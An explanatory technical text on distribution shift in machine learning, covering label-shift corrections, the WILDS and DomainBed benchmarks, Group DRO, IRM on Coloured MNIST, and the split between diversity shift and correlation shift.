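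The balancing step removes most of the difference in class rates, so that the adaptation method can deal with differences in appearance. The final step adjusts the outputs to match the estimated class rates in the test domain. This is easy because the training classes are already balanced, so each class's weight is proportional to its estimated rate. The two steps often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points under large label shifts, and made a difference of less than half a point when the class rates had not changed.

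The remedy also did better than methods designed for this problem. Versions of DANN with estimated class weights improved on plain DANN, but under severe shift they often did worse than standard training. The best method varied with the type of data. For images, it was FixMatch, a form of self-training, with both corrections, and for tables it was a variant of DANN with both corrections. For text, it was standard training with adjusted outputs, so the adaptation methods added nothing beyond the correction for class rates.

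The estimated class rates were useful even though P(X|Y) changed, which violates the estimators' assumption. This is encouraging, but the benchmark tests only a certain kind of departure from label shift, because Garg and colleagues always changed the class rates directly and never by changing the inputs that cause a class. If clinic B differed by covariate shift, the estimator would still return 40%, and adjusting the outputs would raise the error from 19.4% to 21.6%.

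The results also depend on when training stops. The developer has no labels from the test domain, so Garg and colleagues chose the stopping point by accuracy on held-out training data. They also calculated the results of choosing it by test accuracy, as many earlier studies had done without making this clear. The two methods differed by about 2 points on image data and 8 on tabular data, as much as many of the gains from the remedy.

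In domain generalisation, a developer can apply only part of this remedy, by balancing the classes in the training data. At clinic A, that would raise the share of ill people among positive patients from 47% to 89% and produce a model that follows the test result, which is the rule with guaranteed performance under label shift. But the developer cannot balance the test data or estimate its class rates without patients from clinic B.

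### When the class rates and the inputs both shift

A real clinic B could have a higher rate of illness and also a different mix of patients for other reasons. *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift* (2022) introduced the family of mixed shifts that Tasche analyses, with one factor for the input and one for the label:

$$\frac{P_{\text{test}}(x,y)}{P_{\text{train}}(x,y)} = a(x)\,b(y)$$

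This assumption reduces to label shift if a is constant and to covariate shift if b is constant. It also allows both to vary, which makes it more realistic but much harder to use.

Assume that the shift between the clinics is a label shift followed by a covariate shift. For example, the label shift might raise the share of ill patients from 10% to 20%. Then 24% test positive, and two thirds of those are ill. A covariate shift then raises the positive rate to 38% without changing anyone's probability of illness given the test result. The final share of ill patients is 28.6%, between the answers for pure covariate shift and pure label shift. Other initial label shifts can lead to any final share between 0% and 100% with the same 38% positive rate. Under this assumption alone, the unlabelled data from B therefore contain no information about how many people there are ill.

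Tasche recovers an answer by requiring the label factor b to equal the actual change in class rates. His algorithm extends to numerical labels a method for classes that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002. For classes, the algorithm starts from the old class rates, calculates each new patient's probability of illness, averages these probabilities to get a new rate, and repeats the calculation with that rate. At clinic B the first average is 19.4%, the answer under covariate shift. The next two are 28.1% and 33.8%, and the sequence converges to 40%, the answer under label shift.

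When the input is a single positive or negative result, label shift explains the new positive rate completely. With richer inputs, a change in class rates may explain only part of the change in P(X). The algorithm attributes as much of the change as it can to label shift and the remainder to covariate shift. This assumption may be reasonable for a disease that causes its symptoms, but it would give the wrong answer for a toxin that causes a disease. Tasche notes that an exact fit under this constraint is not always possible.

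Another approach is to train a model for a range of possible shifts without estimating any one of them. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, first estimate P(Y|X) separately for each training domain. They then train a model for the worst case within a set of possible test domains. In this set, P(Y|X) can be any mixture of the estimates within a chosen limit, and the inputs can differ slightly from the unlabelled test data. On digit images and on datasets with spurious correlations, including Waterbirds, their method outperformed existing ones, especially when there were very few test inputs.

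Success depends on how varied the training domains are. If the developer also had records from a clinic where 84% of positive patients were ill, a suitable mixture could cover clinic B under label shift. When there is only one training domain, Kim and colleagues create artificial ones by drawing random samples from it. Random samples from clinic A would all have a rate close to 47%, so no mixture of them would come near 84%.

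Neither of these methods works without inputs from the test domain. For domain generalisation proper, Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, derive a bound that treats the two kinds of change separately. The error in a new domain is at most the sum of

- the average error in the training domains,
- the change in each class's rate multiplied by the model's training error on that class, added up over the classes,
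- a term that grows with the change in the features of each class.

Under label shift the features of each class do not change, so the last term is zero. The model that always answers "healthy" has an average error of 10% at clinic A, with an error of 100% on ill patients and zero on healthy ones. The rate of illness changes by 30 points, so the bound for clinic B is 10% + 30% = 40%, which is exactly the error there. For a model that follows the test, the bound is 11% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 20%, and the actual error is 14%. The bound is therefore lower for the model that does better at clinic B, because a low error on every class matters more than a low average error when class rates may change.

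Yeom and colleagues build a training method, RC-Align, on this bound, but it is less convincing as a solution to changing class rates. They argue that ordinary training already controls the class-rate term, because a lower average error means a lower error on each class. Clinic A is a counterexample, because the rule with the lowest average error there misses every ill patient. To control the change in features, RC-Align adds a loss that pulls each example towards the average features of its class in other domains. They prove that the change in features is at most this loss plus two other terms. But one of those terms is the diameter of the feature space, the largest possible distance between two points in it, which the change in features can never exceed. The inequality would therefore hold even if the loss did nothing useful. Yeom and colleagues do report higher accuracy than earlier methods,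 on standard benchmarks and on data where some classes are rare, so the loss may well help for reasons that the theorem does not explain.

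## Ten real-world datasets with shared or separate domains

The clinic example had a single input with two values, so we could calculate exactly what each method would do, but with photographs and text researchers have to measure it. Koh and colleagues built WILDS for this purpose from ten datasets with real applications, including tissue slides, product reviews and Python code. Most benchmarks at the time used artificial shifts, such as recoloured digits, or combined unrelated collections, such as cartoons and photographs. These benchmarks isolate one change cleanly, but methods that succeed on them may not succeed on other shifts. For example, one method that made models more robust on a standard image dataset made them consistently less robust on satellite images.

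Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which the shift greatly reduced the performance of standard models. They left out several real shifts that did little harm. For example, models that recognise which objects appear in a street scene did about as well in new weather and new places. WILDS can therefore show how much a real shift may reduce performance, but not how often real shifts do so.

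### Overlap as part of the definition

Each example in WILDS has an input, a label and a domain d. The training and test data are mixtures of domains with weights $q_d^{\text{train}}$ and $q_d^{\text{test}}$, as in the definition of subpopulation shift, except that a weight may now be zero. Let $D_{\text{train}}$ be the set of domains with a positive weight in training and $D_{\text{test}}$ the set with a positive weight in testing. Then

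- domain generalisation means that $D_{\text{train}} \cap D_{\text{test}} = \varnothing$, so no test domain occurs in training, and the usual score is average accuracy on the test data;
- subpopulation shift means that $D_{\text{test}} \subseteq D_{\text{train}}$, so every test domain occurs in training but the weights differ, and the usual score is accuracy on the worst test domain.

Both definitions are compatible with covariate shift, label shift and conditional shift, because they specify only which domains occur. If the training and test domains are shared, the developer has examples from every test domain, though perhaps very few. If they are separate, the definition does not restrict the distribution of a new domain. Koh and colleagues note that the problem is tractable only because new domains are typically similar to the old ones.

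### Four datasets

Camelyon17 consists of about 450,000 small patches from 50 slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model predicts whether the centre of a patch contains tumour tissue. Three hospitals provide the training data, a fourth provides the data for tuning, and the fifth provides the test data. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth because its patches looked the most distinctive. They balanced the data so that half the patches in every split contain a tumour, which removes any change in class rates. The hospitals differ mainly in staining, the use of dyes to make tissue visible under a microscope, so the shift is mostly a change in P(X|Y), as with new imaging equipment.

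In iWildCam, the class rates change too. The dataset contains 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. Koh and colleagues randomly assigned 243 cameras to training, 32 to validation and 48 to testing. There are 182 labels, including "empty", which applies to about a third of the photographs. The background, angle, lighting and animals differ from camera to camera. A model can therefore learn to predict a species from the clearing where it was photographed, which is misleading at other cameras.

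The score for iWildCam is macro F1. For each species, F1 combines the share of the model's identifications of that species that are correct with the share of photographs of that species that the model finds. Macro F1 is the average over species, so rare species, which ecologists often care most about, count as much as common ones.

CivilComments has shared domains. It consists of about 450,000 comments on online articles, which the model must classify as toxic or not. The domains are mentions of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Toxicity classifiers tend to treat mentions of some identities as a sign of toxicity, so they flag harmless comments. Koh and colleagues split the comments that mention each identity into toxic and non-toxic, which gives 16 groups, and report the lowest accuracy among them. If they split the comments only by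 identity, a model could be equally accurate on two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing toxic comments about the other.

The groups occur in similar proportions in the CivilComments training and test sets. The shift comes from scoring each of the 16 groups separately, which in effect treats each group as its own test distribution.

FMoW combines both settings. Its inputs are satellite images, its labels are 62 types of building or land use, and each domain is a year and a region. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, so the years are separate. Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania occur in both sets, so the regions are shared. The score is accuracy on the worst region. In Koh and colleagues' example, a standard model is 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% accurate in Africa.

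A shortage of African training images does not fully explain this. Oceania has even fewer images, but accuracy there was 59.1%. On held-out images from before 2013, accuracy was 69.1% in Africa and 61.4% in the Americas, so Africa was the worst region only on later images. Africa's mix of buildings is very different from other regions', with fewer recreational facilities and more single-unit homes, so Koh and colleagues suggest label shift as a partial cause. However, they found no comparable change in class rates between the two periods. They also suggest that Africa may have changed more than other regions between 2002 and 2018.

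Whether the training and test domains overlap depends on which property of the data defines a domain. The training and test comments in CivilComments come from different articles, so the same split would count as domain generalisation if the articles were the domains. Koh and colleagues chose the domains based on which differences would matter in use. They wanted to know whether a moderation system, which will always have to handle comments on new articles, works equally well on comments about different groups of people.

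### Group DRO

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) is a common method for shared groups. The version in WILDS comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). It minimises the loss on the worst training group, which is the training counterpart of worst-group accuracy. Training requires a group label for every example, but the model can make predictions without one.

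Calculating the loss on every group before each update would be slow, so the algorithm keeps a running weight for each group:

1. Give every group a starting weight, with the weights summing to one.
2. Pick a group at random, with equal probability for each, and pick an example from it.
3. Calculate the model's loss on the example and multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
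4. Rescale the weights so that they sum to one again.
5. Change the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, with the size of the change multiplied by the group's weight.
6. Return to step 2.

Groups with high losses gain weight, and the others lose it. Suppose one group has a steady loss of 2, another has a steady loss of 0.5, and η is 0.01, the default. After 100 draws from each, the ratio of the first group's weight to the second's has grown by a factor of exp(1.5), or about 4.5. The model then learns mostly from the harder group until that group's loss falls. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the highest average loss at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

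Group DRO suits shared groups because the loss on any mixture of them cannot exceed the loss on the worst group. An unseen domain is generally not a mixture of the training domains, so its loss can be far higher than that of the worst training domain. On Camelyon17, Group DRO gives the most weight to the hardest of the three training hospitals, which helps at the fifth hospital only if the slides there are difficult for similar reasons.

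Even for shared groups, the guarantee requires a low loss on the group's true distribution, but the algorithm is trained only on a sample. A large network can fit every training example, which brings the training loss close to zero on all groups, so Group DRO has no high-loss group to prioritise. This happened on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs used to train a model to predict whether a person is blond. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Standard training and Group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group.

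Sagawa and colleagues then increased the L2 penalty on large parameters a thousandfold, so that the network could no longer fit every training example. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose to 86.7% with Group DRO but fell to 37.8% with standard training. When the network has to make some mistakes, they fall in the rare groups under standard training but not under Group DRO. Stopping training early had a similar effect. This matches Byrd and Lipton's finding that importance weights lose their effect once a network fits all its training data.

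Small groups are also easier to overfit. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tunable constant. In Waterbirds, this term is about eight times as large for the smallest group (56 images) as for the largest (3,498 images). Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

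Sampling every group equally often is simpler and gave much of the benefit on Waterbirds. It reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 91.4% for the best version of Group DRO and 63.7% for standard training. But equal sampling fixes the weights regardless of how hard each group is. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, worst-group accuracy was 64.8% with equal sampling, 66.4% with standard training and 77.7% with Group DRO.

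Adjusting the weights by loss has its own weakness when one group has many incorrect labels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the model must either memorise those labels or end training with unequal losses. If the losses stay unequal, the noisy group keeps gaining weight, even though other groups might benefit more from further training.

### Where the methods helped

Koh and colleagues compared standard training with Group DRO, CORAL and IRM. IRM penalises features whose best linear classifier differs between domains. The table gives the results on the shifted test data, where higher scores are better.

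| Dataset | Test domains | Score | Standard training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | Average accuracy | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| iWildCam | New cameras | Macro F1 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| CivilComments | Shared identities | Worst-group accuracy | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | New years, shared regions | Worst-region accuracy | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |

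The three methods did much better than standard training on CivilComments, the only one of the four datasets with no unseen domains. On the other three, the only improvement was a small one for CORAL on iWildCam. The remaining six WILDS datasets all involve unseen domains, and no method beat standard training on any of them.

Most of the gain on CivilComments came from balancing the classes, so it does not show that these methods work when domains are shared. Toxic comments are a minority, and the standard model was worse at recognising them. When Koh and colleagues sampled toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, without using the identities, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2%. Group DRO reached 70.0%, but the difference is within the variation between training runs. Their versions of CORAL and IRM sampled equally from four groups, defined by the label and by whether the comment mentioned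 Black identity. The same sampling without a penalty gave 66.2%, so the penalties made almost no difference.

Group DRO used the same four groups, although the score covers 16. It slightly improved accuracy on comments that mention Black identity but reduced it on some others, including non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ identity. A version with a separate group for every combination of label and identities did about as well.

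Balancing the classes does not always help. It raised performance by 13 points on CivilComments but lowered it by about 5 points on iWildCam, to a macro F1 of 26.2.

The FMoW result is a poor test of Group DRO, because Koh and colleagues grouped the training data by year but scored the method on its worst region, so training did not target the measure used for evaluation. Grouping by region might not have helped either. Africa was one of the easiest regions before 2013, so Group DRO would probably have given it little weight in training, even though it later became the hardest.

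Results on Camelyon17 vary considerably by chance. Koh and colleagues trained each type of model ten times from different random starting points, and the standard models' accuracy at the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Group DRO was 1.9 points less accurate than standard training there, which could easily be chance. CORAL was 10.8 points less accurate, and this difference is probably real because it is over three times its standard error. But at the fourth hospital, which developers use for tuning, CORAL was slightly more accurate than standard training (86.2% against 84.9%). A developer with labelled data from four hospitals would therefore have had reason to choose CORAL, although it did worst at the fifth, the test hospital.

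Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, compared in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance in the same results. Of the nine datasets with results for CORAL, standard training had better out-of-distribution performance on seven, but CORAL had the smaller gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance on seven. On FMoW, for example, worst-region accuracy fell by 23.3 points with CORAL and 26.0 with standard training, but CORAL's in-distribution accuracy was 3.3 points lower. A smaller gap isn't useful if it comes from worse in-distribution performance.

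Sener and Koltun suspect that penalties such as CORAL's interfere with learning the task. They instead let each update reduce the penalty only while staying close to the ordinary training gradient, and they shrink the permitted distance during training. They report significant improvements on WILDS for several methods. They acknowledge that the approach makes no sense when the training domains contain a strong misleading cue, because a model must then give up some in-distribution accuracy to do well on other domains.

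### How much of the drop the shift causes

Out-of-distribution accuracy means little without a baseline. The usual baseline is accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, which Koh and colleagues call the train-to-train comparison. The developer can use the same model for both measurements, but the test data differ. If tumours are harder to recognise on slides from the fifth hospital, accuracy will fall there even for a model trained on slides from that hospital.

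A test-to-test comparison avoids this problem. The developer trains a second model on the test domains and evaluates both models on the same held-out test data, so any difference in performance comes from what the models learned. For a fair comparison, the second model needs as many labelled examples as the first, and none of the ten WILDS datasets has that many from its test domains.

Koh and colleagues therefore used a mixed-to-test comparison where they could. The second model trains on a mixture of data from the training and test domains, usually with the same total number of examples. This still holds the test data fixed, but it may understate how much the shift lowers performance, since the second model has to fit both distributions and trains on fewer examples from the test domains.

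Write A(S→T) for the accuracy of a model trained on S and tested on T. The train-to-train gap then splits into two parts:

$$A(\text{train}\to\text{train}) - A(\text{train}\to\text{test}) = \big[A(\text{train}\to\text{train}) - A(\text{mix}\to\text{test})\big] + \big[A(\text{mix}\to\text{test}) - A(\text{train}\to\text{test})\big]$$

The last bracket is the mixed-to-test gap. The first mostly reflects how much harder the test data are, plus any performance the mixed model loses by fitting both distributions. For worst-region accuracy on FMoW, the first bracket is 9.7 points and the last is 16.3, for a total of 26.0.

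The table shows how much the two comparisons differ. It also includes GlobalWheat, another WILDS dataset, in which a model trained on photographs of European wheat fields has to find wheat heads in photographs of fields elsewhere.

| Dataset | Comparison | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| Camelyon17 | Mixed-to-test | 82.9 | 71.0 | 11.9 |
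| FMoW, worst region | Train-to-train | 58.3 | 32.3 | 26.0 |
| FMoW, worst region | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| GlobalWheat | Train-to-train | 77.1 | 51.2 | 25.9 |
| GlobalWheat | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |

The apparent drop in performance from the shift is between a third and a half smaller when the test data stay fixed. For wheat, this is because densely packed heads are harder to tell apart and some regions grow wheat more densely. For Camelyon17, the shift probably lowers performance by more than 11.9 points. Koh and colleagues added only one of the test hospital's ten slides to the training data, because they needed the others for testing, so the mixed model had little data from which to learn that hospital's staining.

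The gap also depends on which data developers use to tune the model. The 22.9-point gap on Camelyon17 is for models tuned on data from the fourth hospital. Tuning instead on held-out patches from the three training hospitals raised in-distribution accuracy to 98.7% and lowered accuracy at the fifth hospital to 65.8%, a gap of 32.9 points.

Worst-region accuracy is also hard to compare because the worst region can change. Africa was the worst region in the later FMoW images but not in the earlier ones, so the 26-point gap is between different regions. Within Africa, accuracy fell by 36.8 points.

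On iWildCam, Koh and colleagues used only the train-to-train comparison, which gave a drop in macro F1 from 47.0 to 31.0. They argue that this is reasonable because they assigned many cameras to the splits at random, so the new cameras should be about as difficult as the old ones. Average accuracy fell much less, by 4.1 points, from 75.7% to 71.6%. Accuracy on the 32 validation cameras was 62.7%, partly because fewer of their photographs were empty.

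CivilComments has the largest gap of the four, 36.2 points, and the weakest basis for comparison. The in-distribution figure of 92.2% is the standard model's average accuracy over all comments, while the out-of-distribution figure of 56.0% is its accuracy on the worst group. Comments about some identities may be inherently harder to judge, for instance because annotators disagreed about them more often. A test-to-test comparison could show whether they are, but the groups are too small, with comments that mention Black identity making up less than 4% of the training data.

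Koh and colleagues rejected a dataset of pedestrian stops by the New York police under "stop-and-frisk", a policy they oppose as discriminatory. The model predicts whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. At a threshold that finds 60% of all weapons, 36.2% of the White pedestrians it flagged had a weapon, but only 13.5% of the Black pedestrians it flagged did. The mix of groups in the training data did not cause this disparity, although comparing the two groups' figures would suggest a severe subpopulation shift. There were enough data for a test-to-test comparison, so Koh and colleagues trained a second model on the same number of stops, all of Black pedestrians. Its figure for Black pedestrians was 13.1%, no better than before. Group DRO would therefore be unlikely to reduce the disparity. Koh and colleagues suggest that the records are noisier for some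 groups, possibly because of biased policing.

### Later results

Results on Camelyon17 have improved greatly. Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, a compilation of published scores, lists 95.4% for a self-supervised vision transformer, a network that first learns from unlabelled images. It also lists 92.1% for standard training with targeted augmentation, which alters the training images to imitate known differences between hospitals. Both scores are close to or above the original models' accuracy at their own training hospitals. The version of CORAL with Sener and Koltun's constraint reached only 75.2%.

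Targeted augmentation depends on knowing what changes between hospitals. Koh and colleagues expected this. Earlier work had shown that varying the stain colours could close the gap on similar data, so they set up a separate leaderboard for methods using colour-specific techniques or pretrained networks. The high scores show that methods can overcome a known and specific shift, but they are weaker evidence that a general method could cope with a hospital that differs in some other way.

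On iWildCam, the largest gains came from better pretrained networks. Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)* lists a macro F1 of 41.4 for standard training with a large vision transformer, more than 10 points above the original result with a smaller network. CORAL with Sener and Koltun's constraint reached 34.6. FLYP, a method of fine-tuning large pretrained networks, has the top score, 46.0. This is close to the 47.0 that the original model scored at its training cameras, but the shift may still lower performance, since a stronger network would probably do better at those cameras too.

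Other researchers have used unlabelled data, which turns the task into domain adaptation. Version 2.0 of WILDS added such data to eight of the datasets and kept the labelled data and scores unchanged, so earlier results remain comparable. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) tested methods in which a model adapts to the test inputs by learning from its own predictions or recomputing its internal averages. Accuracy improved on Camelyon17 but not on FMoW. This is probably because the Camelyon17 test patches all come from one hospital and differ consistently from the training data, while each FMoW test set mixes images from every region, so no single adjustment suits them all.

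Later papers can also describe a benchmark's split differently from the original. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that a new way of fine-tuning CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions, consistently improves robustness on FMoW. It describes a training set of over 340,000 images from 45 countries and a test set from 17 countries withheld from training. In WILDS, the FMoW training set has 76,863 images, and the split separates years and exact locations but not countries. If the experiments used the split the paper describes, they measured generalisation to new countries, and the results are not comparable with the original scores for new years and shared regions.

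## Drawings, camera traps and coloured digits

Koh and colleagues found almost no gains from specialised methods on unseen domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, reached a similar conclusion on older datasets, for which earlier papers had reported steady progress. Those papers used different networks, image processing and tuning, so their results were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore built DomainBed, a program that runs every method under the same conditions. The first version covered standard training, eight specialised methods and seven image datasets.

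DomainBed uses leave-one-domain-out testing. A dataset with four domains gives four experiments, each of which tests on a different domain and trains on the other three. The dataset's score is the average of the four test accuracies. WILDS uses a single fixed split for each dataset.

PACS, one of the seven datasets, contains 9,991 images in seven classes, and its domains are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Terra Incognita, like iWildCam, consists of camera-trap photographs. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) collected photographs from 20 camera traps and found that classifiers trained at a few locations did poorly at new ones. DomainBed uses 24,788 photographs from four locations, in ten classes. Coloured MNIST consists of handwritten digits in two artificial colours. The colour is correlated with the label in every domain, but the correlation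 is reversed in one of them.

### Tuning without the test domain

Every method has hyperparameters, which are settings that the developer chooses before training, such as the strength of a penalty. The usual way to choose them is to try several values on held-out data from the test distribution, but in domain generalisation the developer has no such data. DomainBed compares three ways of choosing:

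- Training-domain validation holds back a fifth of each training domain and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on those images.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains a model without one of the training domains, measures its accuracy there, and does the same for each of the other training domains. It picks the settings with the highest average accuracy and then trains a final model on all the training domains.
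- Test-domain validation picks the settings with the highest accuracy on part of the test domain. This breaks the rules of domain generalisation, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use it only to estimate how much better tuning might achieve.

They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test domain and repeated the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks.

With training-domain validation, standard training averaged 67.0% accuracy over the seven datasets. CORAL did best, with 67.2%, and Group DRO did worst, with 65.5%. Under all three ways of tuning, no method beat standard training by more than one percentage point. Standard training also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the comparison. On PACS, for example, it reached 85.7%, against 84.5%. They credit a larger network, strong data augmentation (random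 changes to the training images) and careful tuning. They say the same techniques might also improve some of the competing methods.

An average over seven datasets can hide large differences that cancel out. With test-domain validation, IRM averaged 69.2% and standard training 68.9%. But IRM was 11.7 points better on Coloured MNIST, 2.5 points worse on PACS and 5.6 points worse on DomainNet, a large collection of photographs, paintings and drawings.

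### How IRM works

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and Coloured MNIST in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They imagine photographs of cows from two countries. In one country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in the other 90% do. A model trained on all the photographs together may learn to associate green with cows. The difference between 80% and 90% is evidence that this link is unstable, but pooling the photographs discards that evidence.

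Coloured MNIST tests this idea. Arjovsky and colleagues label digits from 0 to 4 as 0 and digits from 5 to 9 as 1, then flip each label with a probability of 25%. They colour an image red if the resulting label is 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the colours for 10% of the images in one training domain, 20% in the other and 90% in the test domain. A model that recognises every digit is right for 75% of the images in each domain, while a model that relies only on colour is right for 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images.

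Standard training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain. IRM reached 70.8% on the training domains and 66.9% on the test domain. A standard model given only grey images, which could not use colour, reached 73.0% on the test domain.

Because the digit does not fully determine the label, this is conditional shift even when the input is the whole image. A red 7 has label 1 with probability 96% in the training domain with the fewest exceptions, and 25% in the test domain. Coloured MNIST is also an example of subpopulation shift if each group is a combination of label and colour, since all four combinations occur in both the training and test data.

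IRM looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every domain. That search is hard to carry out directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty instead:

$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_{e} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1} \big\|^2 \Big)$$

Here Φ is the model, which outputs a higher score when label 1 is more likely, and $R^e$ is its average loss in training domain e. The number w multiplies all the scores and is fixed at 1. The gradient measures whether the loss in a domain would fall if all the scores were scaled up or down slightly. If it is zero in every domain, such rescaling would not lower the loss in any of them. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

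If a model relies on colour, its ideal score is the logarithm of the odds that the colour is right, which is ln 9 (2.2) in the domain with 10% exceptions and ln 4 (1.4) in the domain with 20%. No single score is ideal in both domains, so the model incurs a penalty. If a model relies on the digit, its ideal score is ln 3 (1.1) in both domains, so its penalty is zero. A model that ignores the image also has zero penalty, which is why the formula keeps the ordinary loss.

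IRM's results depend heavily on the strength of its penalty, λ. The colour model with the best compromise score has a lower ordinary loss than the digit model, and its total with the penalty is higher only when λ exceeds about 19. DomainBed draws λ at random between 0.1 and 100,000. Training-domain validation favours values that are too small, because colour is right for 85% of the held-out training images. With this tuning, accuracy on the domain with reversed colours was 10.1% for IRM and 10.0% for standard training. With test-domain validation, the figures were 65.2% and 30.0%. IRM's advantage therefore depended on labelled images from the test domain.

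Leave-one-domain-out testing also makes Coloured MNIST look easier than it is. When the domain with reversed colours is one of the training domains, colour predicts the label correctly for only about half of the pooled images, so a model trained in the standard way learns to use the digit instead. In the two splits where this happens, its accuracy was about 73%, which raised the average for standard training to 52.0%.

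Coloured MNIST suits IRM because it has a single unstable feature, training domains that differ only in that feature, and a digit whose relation to the label never changes. Small changes to the set-up can remove the advantage. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that IRM's penalty fails most clearly when colour has the stable relation to the label and the digit does not. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) uses digits with two colours per label. IRM did no better than standard training there with either of two ways of dividing the data into domains, although a model trained on grey images worked perfectly.

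### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2022), in *OoD-Bench*, offer an explanation for DomainBed's results. They argue that its datasets mix two unlike shifts and that most methods help with at most one of them. They separate the features that determine the label, such as the shape of an aeroplane, from all other features, such as its colour. Let z be a value of these other features, and let p and q be the training and test distributions. The set S contains the values that occur in only one of the two distributions, and the set T contains those that occur in both. Diversity shift and correlation shift are then

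$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac12 \int_S \big|p(z)-q(z)\big|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac12 \int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\;\sum_y \big|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\big|\,dz$$

Both measures run from 0 to 1. Diversity shift measures how much of the data has features that are new or have disappeared, such as pencil lines when the training data contain no sketches. Correlation shift measures how much the link between shared features and the label changes. The square root in its formula gives less weight to features that are rare in either distribution.

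In Coloured MNIST, red and green each make up about half the images in every domain, so colour contributes nothing to diversity shift. Exceptions to the usual pairing of colour and label make up 10% of the training images and 90% of the test images. The probability of each label given the colour therefore changes by 0.8, which makes the correlation shift 0.8.

In terms of the basic definitions, diversity shift is a change in P(X) where the training support does not cover the test support, or the reverse. Correlation shift is a conditional shift for part of the input, such as the background in Waterbirds. P(Y|X) for the whole input may or may not change. Neither measure captures label shift, because Ye and colleagues assume that class rates stay the same and suggest reweighting the data when they differ.

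Ye and colleagues estimate the two quantities as follows:

1. Train a network to tell whether an example comes from the training or the test data, given its input and its label.
2. Take the features that the network computes from the input, and estimate how common each combination of them is in the training data and in the test data.
3. Assign combinations that are almost absent from one of the two to diversity shift, and the rest to correlation shift.
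4. Approximate the integrals by sampling, with Bayes' rule supplying the probability of each label given the features.

On Coloured MNIST with one training domain, the procedure estimated a correlation shift of 0.67 and a diversity shift of zero, which is the right kind of shift but somewhat too low. When the colours had the same relation to the label in both domains but the test digits were blue, it estimated a correlation shift of zero and a diversity shift of 0.93. It also found some correlation shift between the photograph collection ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a newer version that looks the same to people but on which networks do worse.

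Ye and colleagues suggest using the estimates to choose a method, but the procedure needs labelled examples from the test domain, so it is more useful for sorting benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks they measured had mainly one kind of shift. PACS, Terra Incognita, Camelyon17 and Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles) have mainly diversity shift. Coloured MNIST, a modified version of CelebA, and NICO (photographs of animals and vehicles in different contexts) have mainly correlation shift.

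### Methods that change places

Ye and colleagues tested standard training and 15 other methods on these seven datasets. On each dataset, a method scored +1 if its accuracy was higher than standard training's by more than the standard error of standard training's accuracy, −1 if it was lower by more than that, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the accuracies and total scores for six methods. During training, RSC switches off the features that a network relies on most, MMD matches feature distributions across domains, and VREx penalises differences in average loss between domains.

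| Method | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | Camelyon17 | Diversity score | Coloured MNIST | CelebA | NICO | Correlation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 81.5 | 63.3 | 42.6 | 94.7 | 0 | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 | 0 |
| RSC | 82.8 | 62.9 | 43.6 | 94.9 | +2 | 28.6 | 85.9 | 74.3 | −1 |
| MMD | 81.7 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 94.9 | +2 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 | −1 |
| VREx | 81.8 | 63.5 | 40.7 | 94.1 | −1 | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 | +1 |
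| Group DRO | 80.4 | 63.2 | 36.8 | 95.2 | −1 | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 | +1 |
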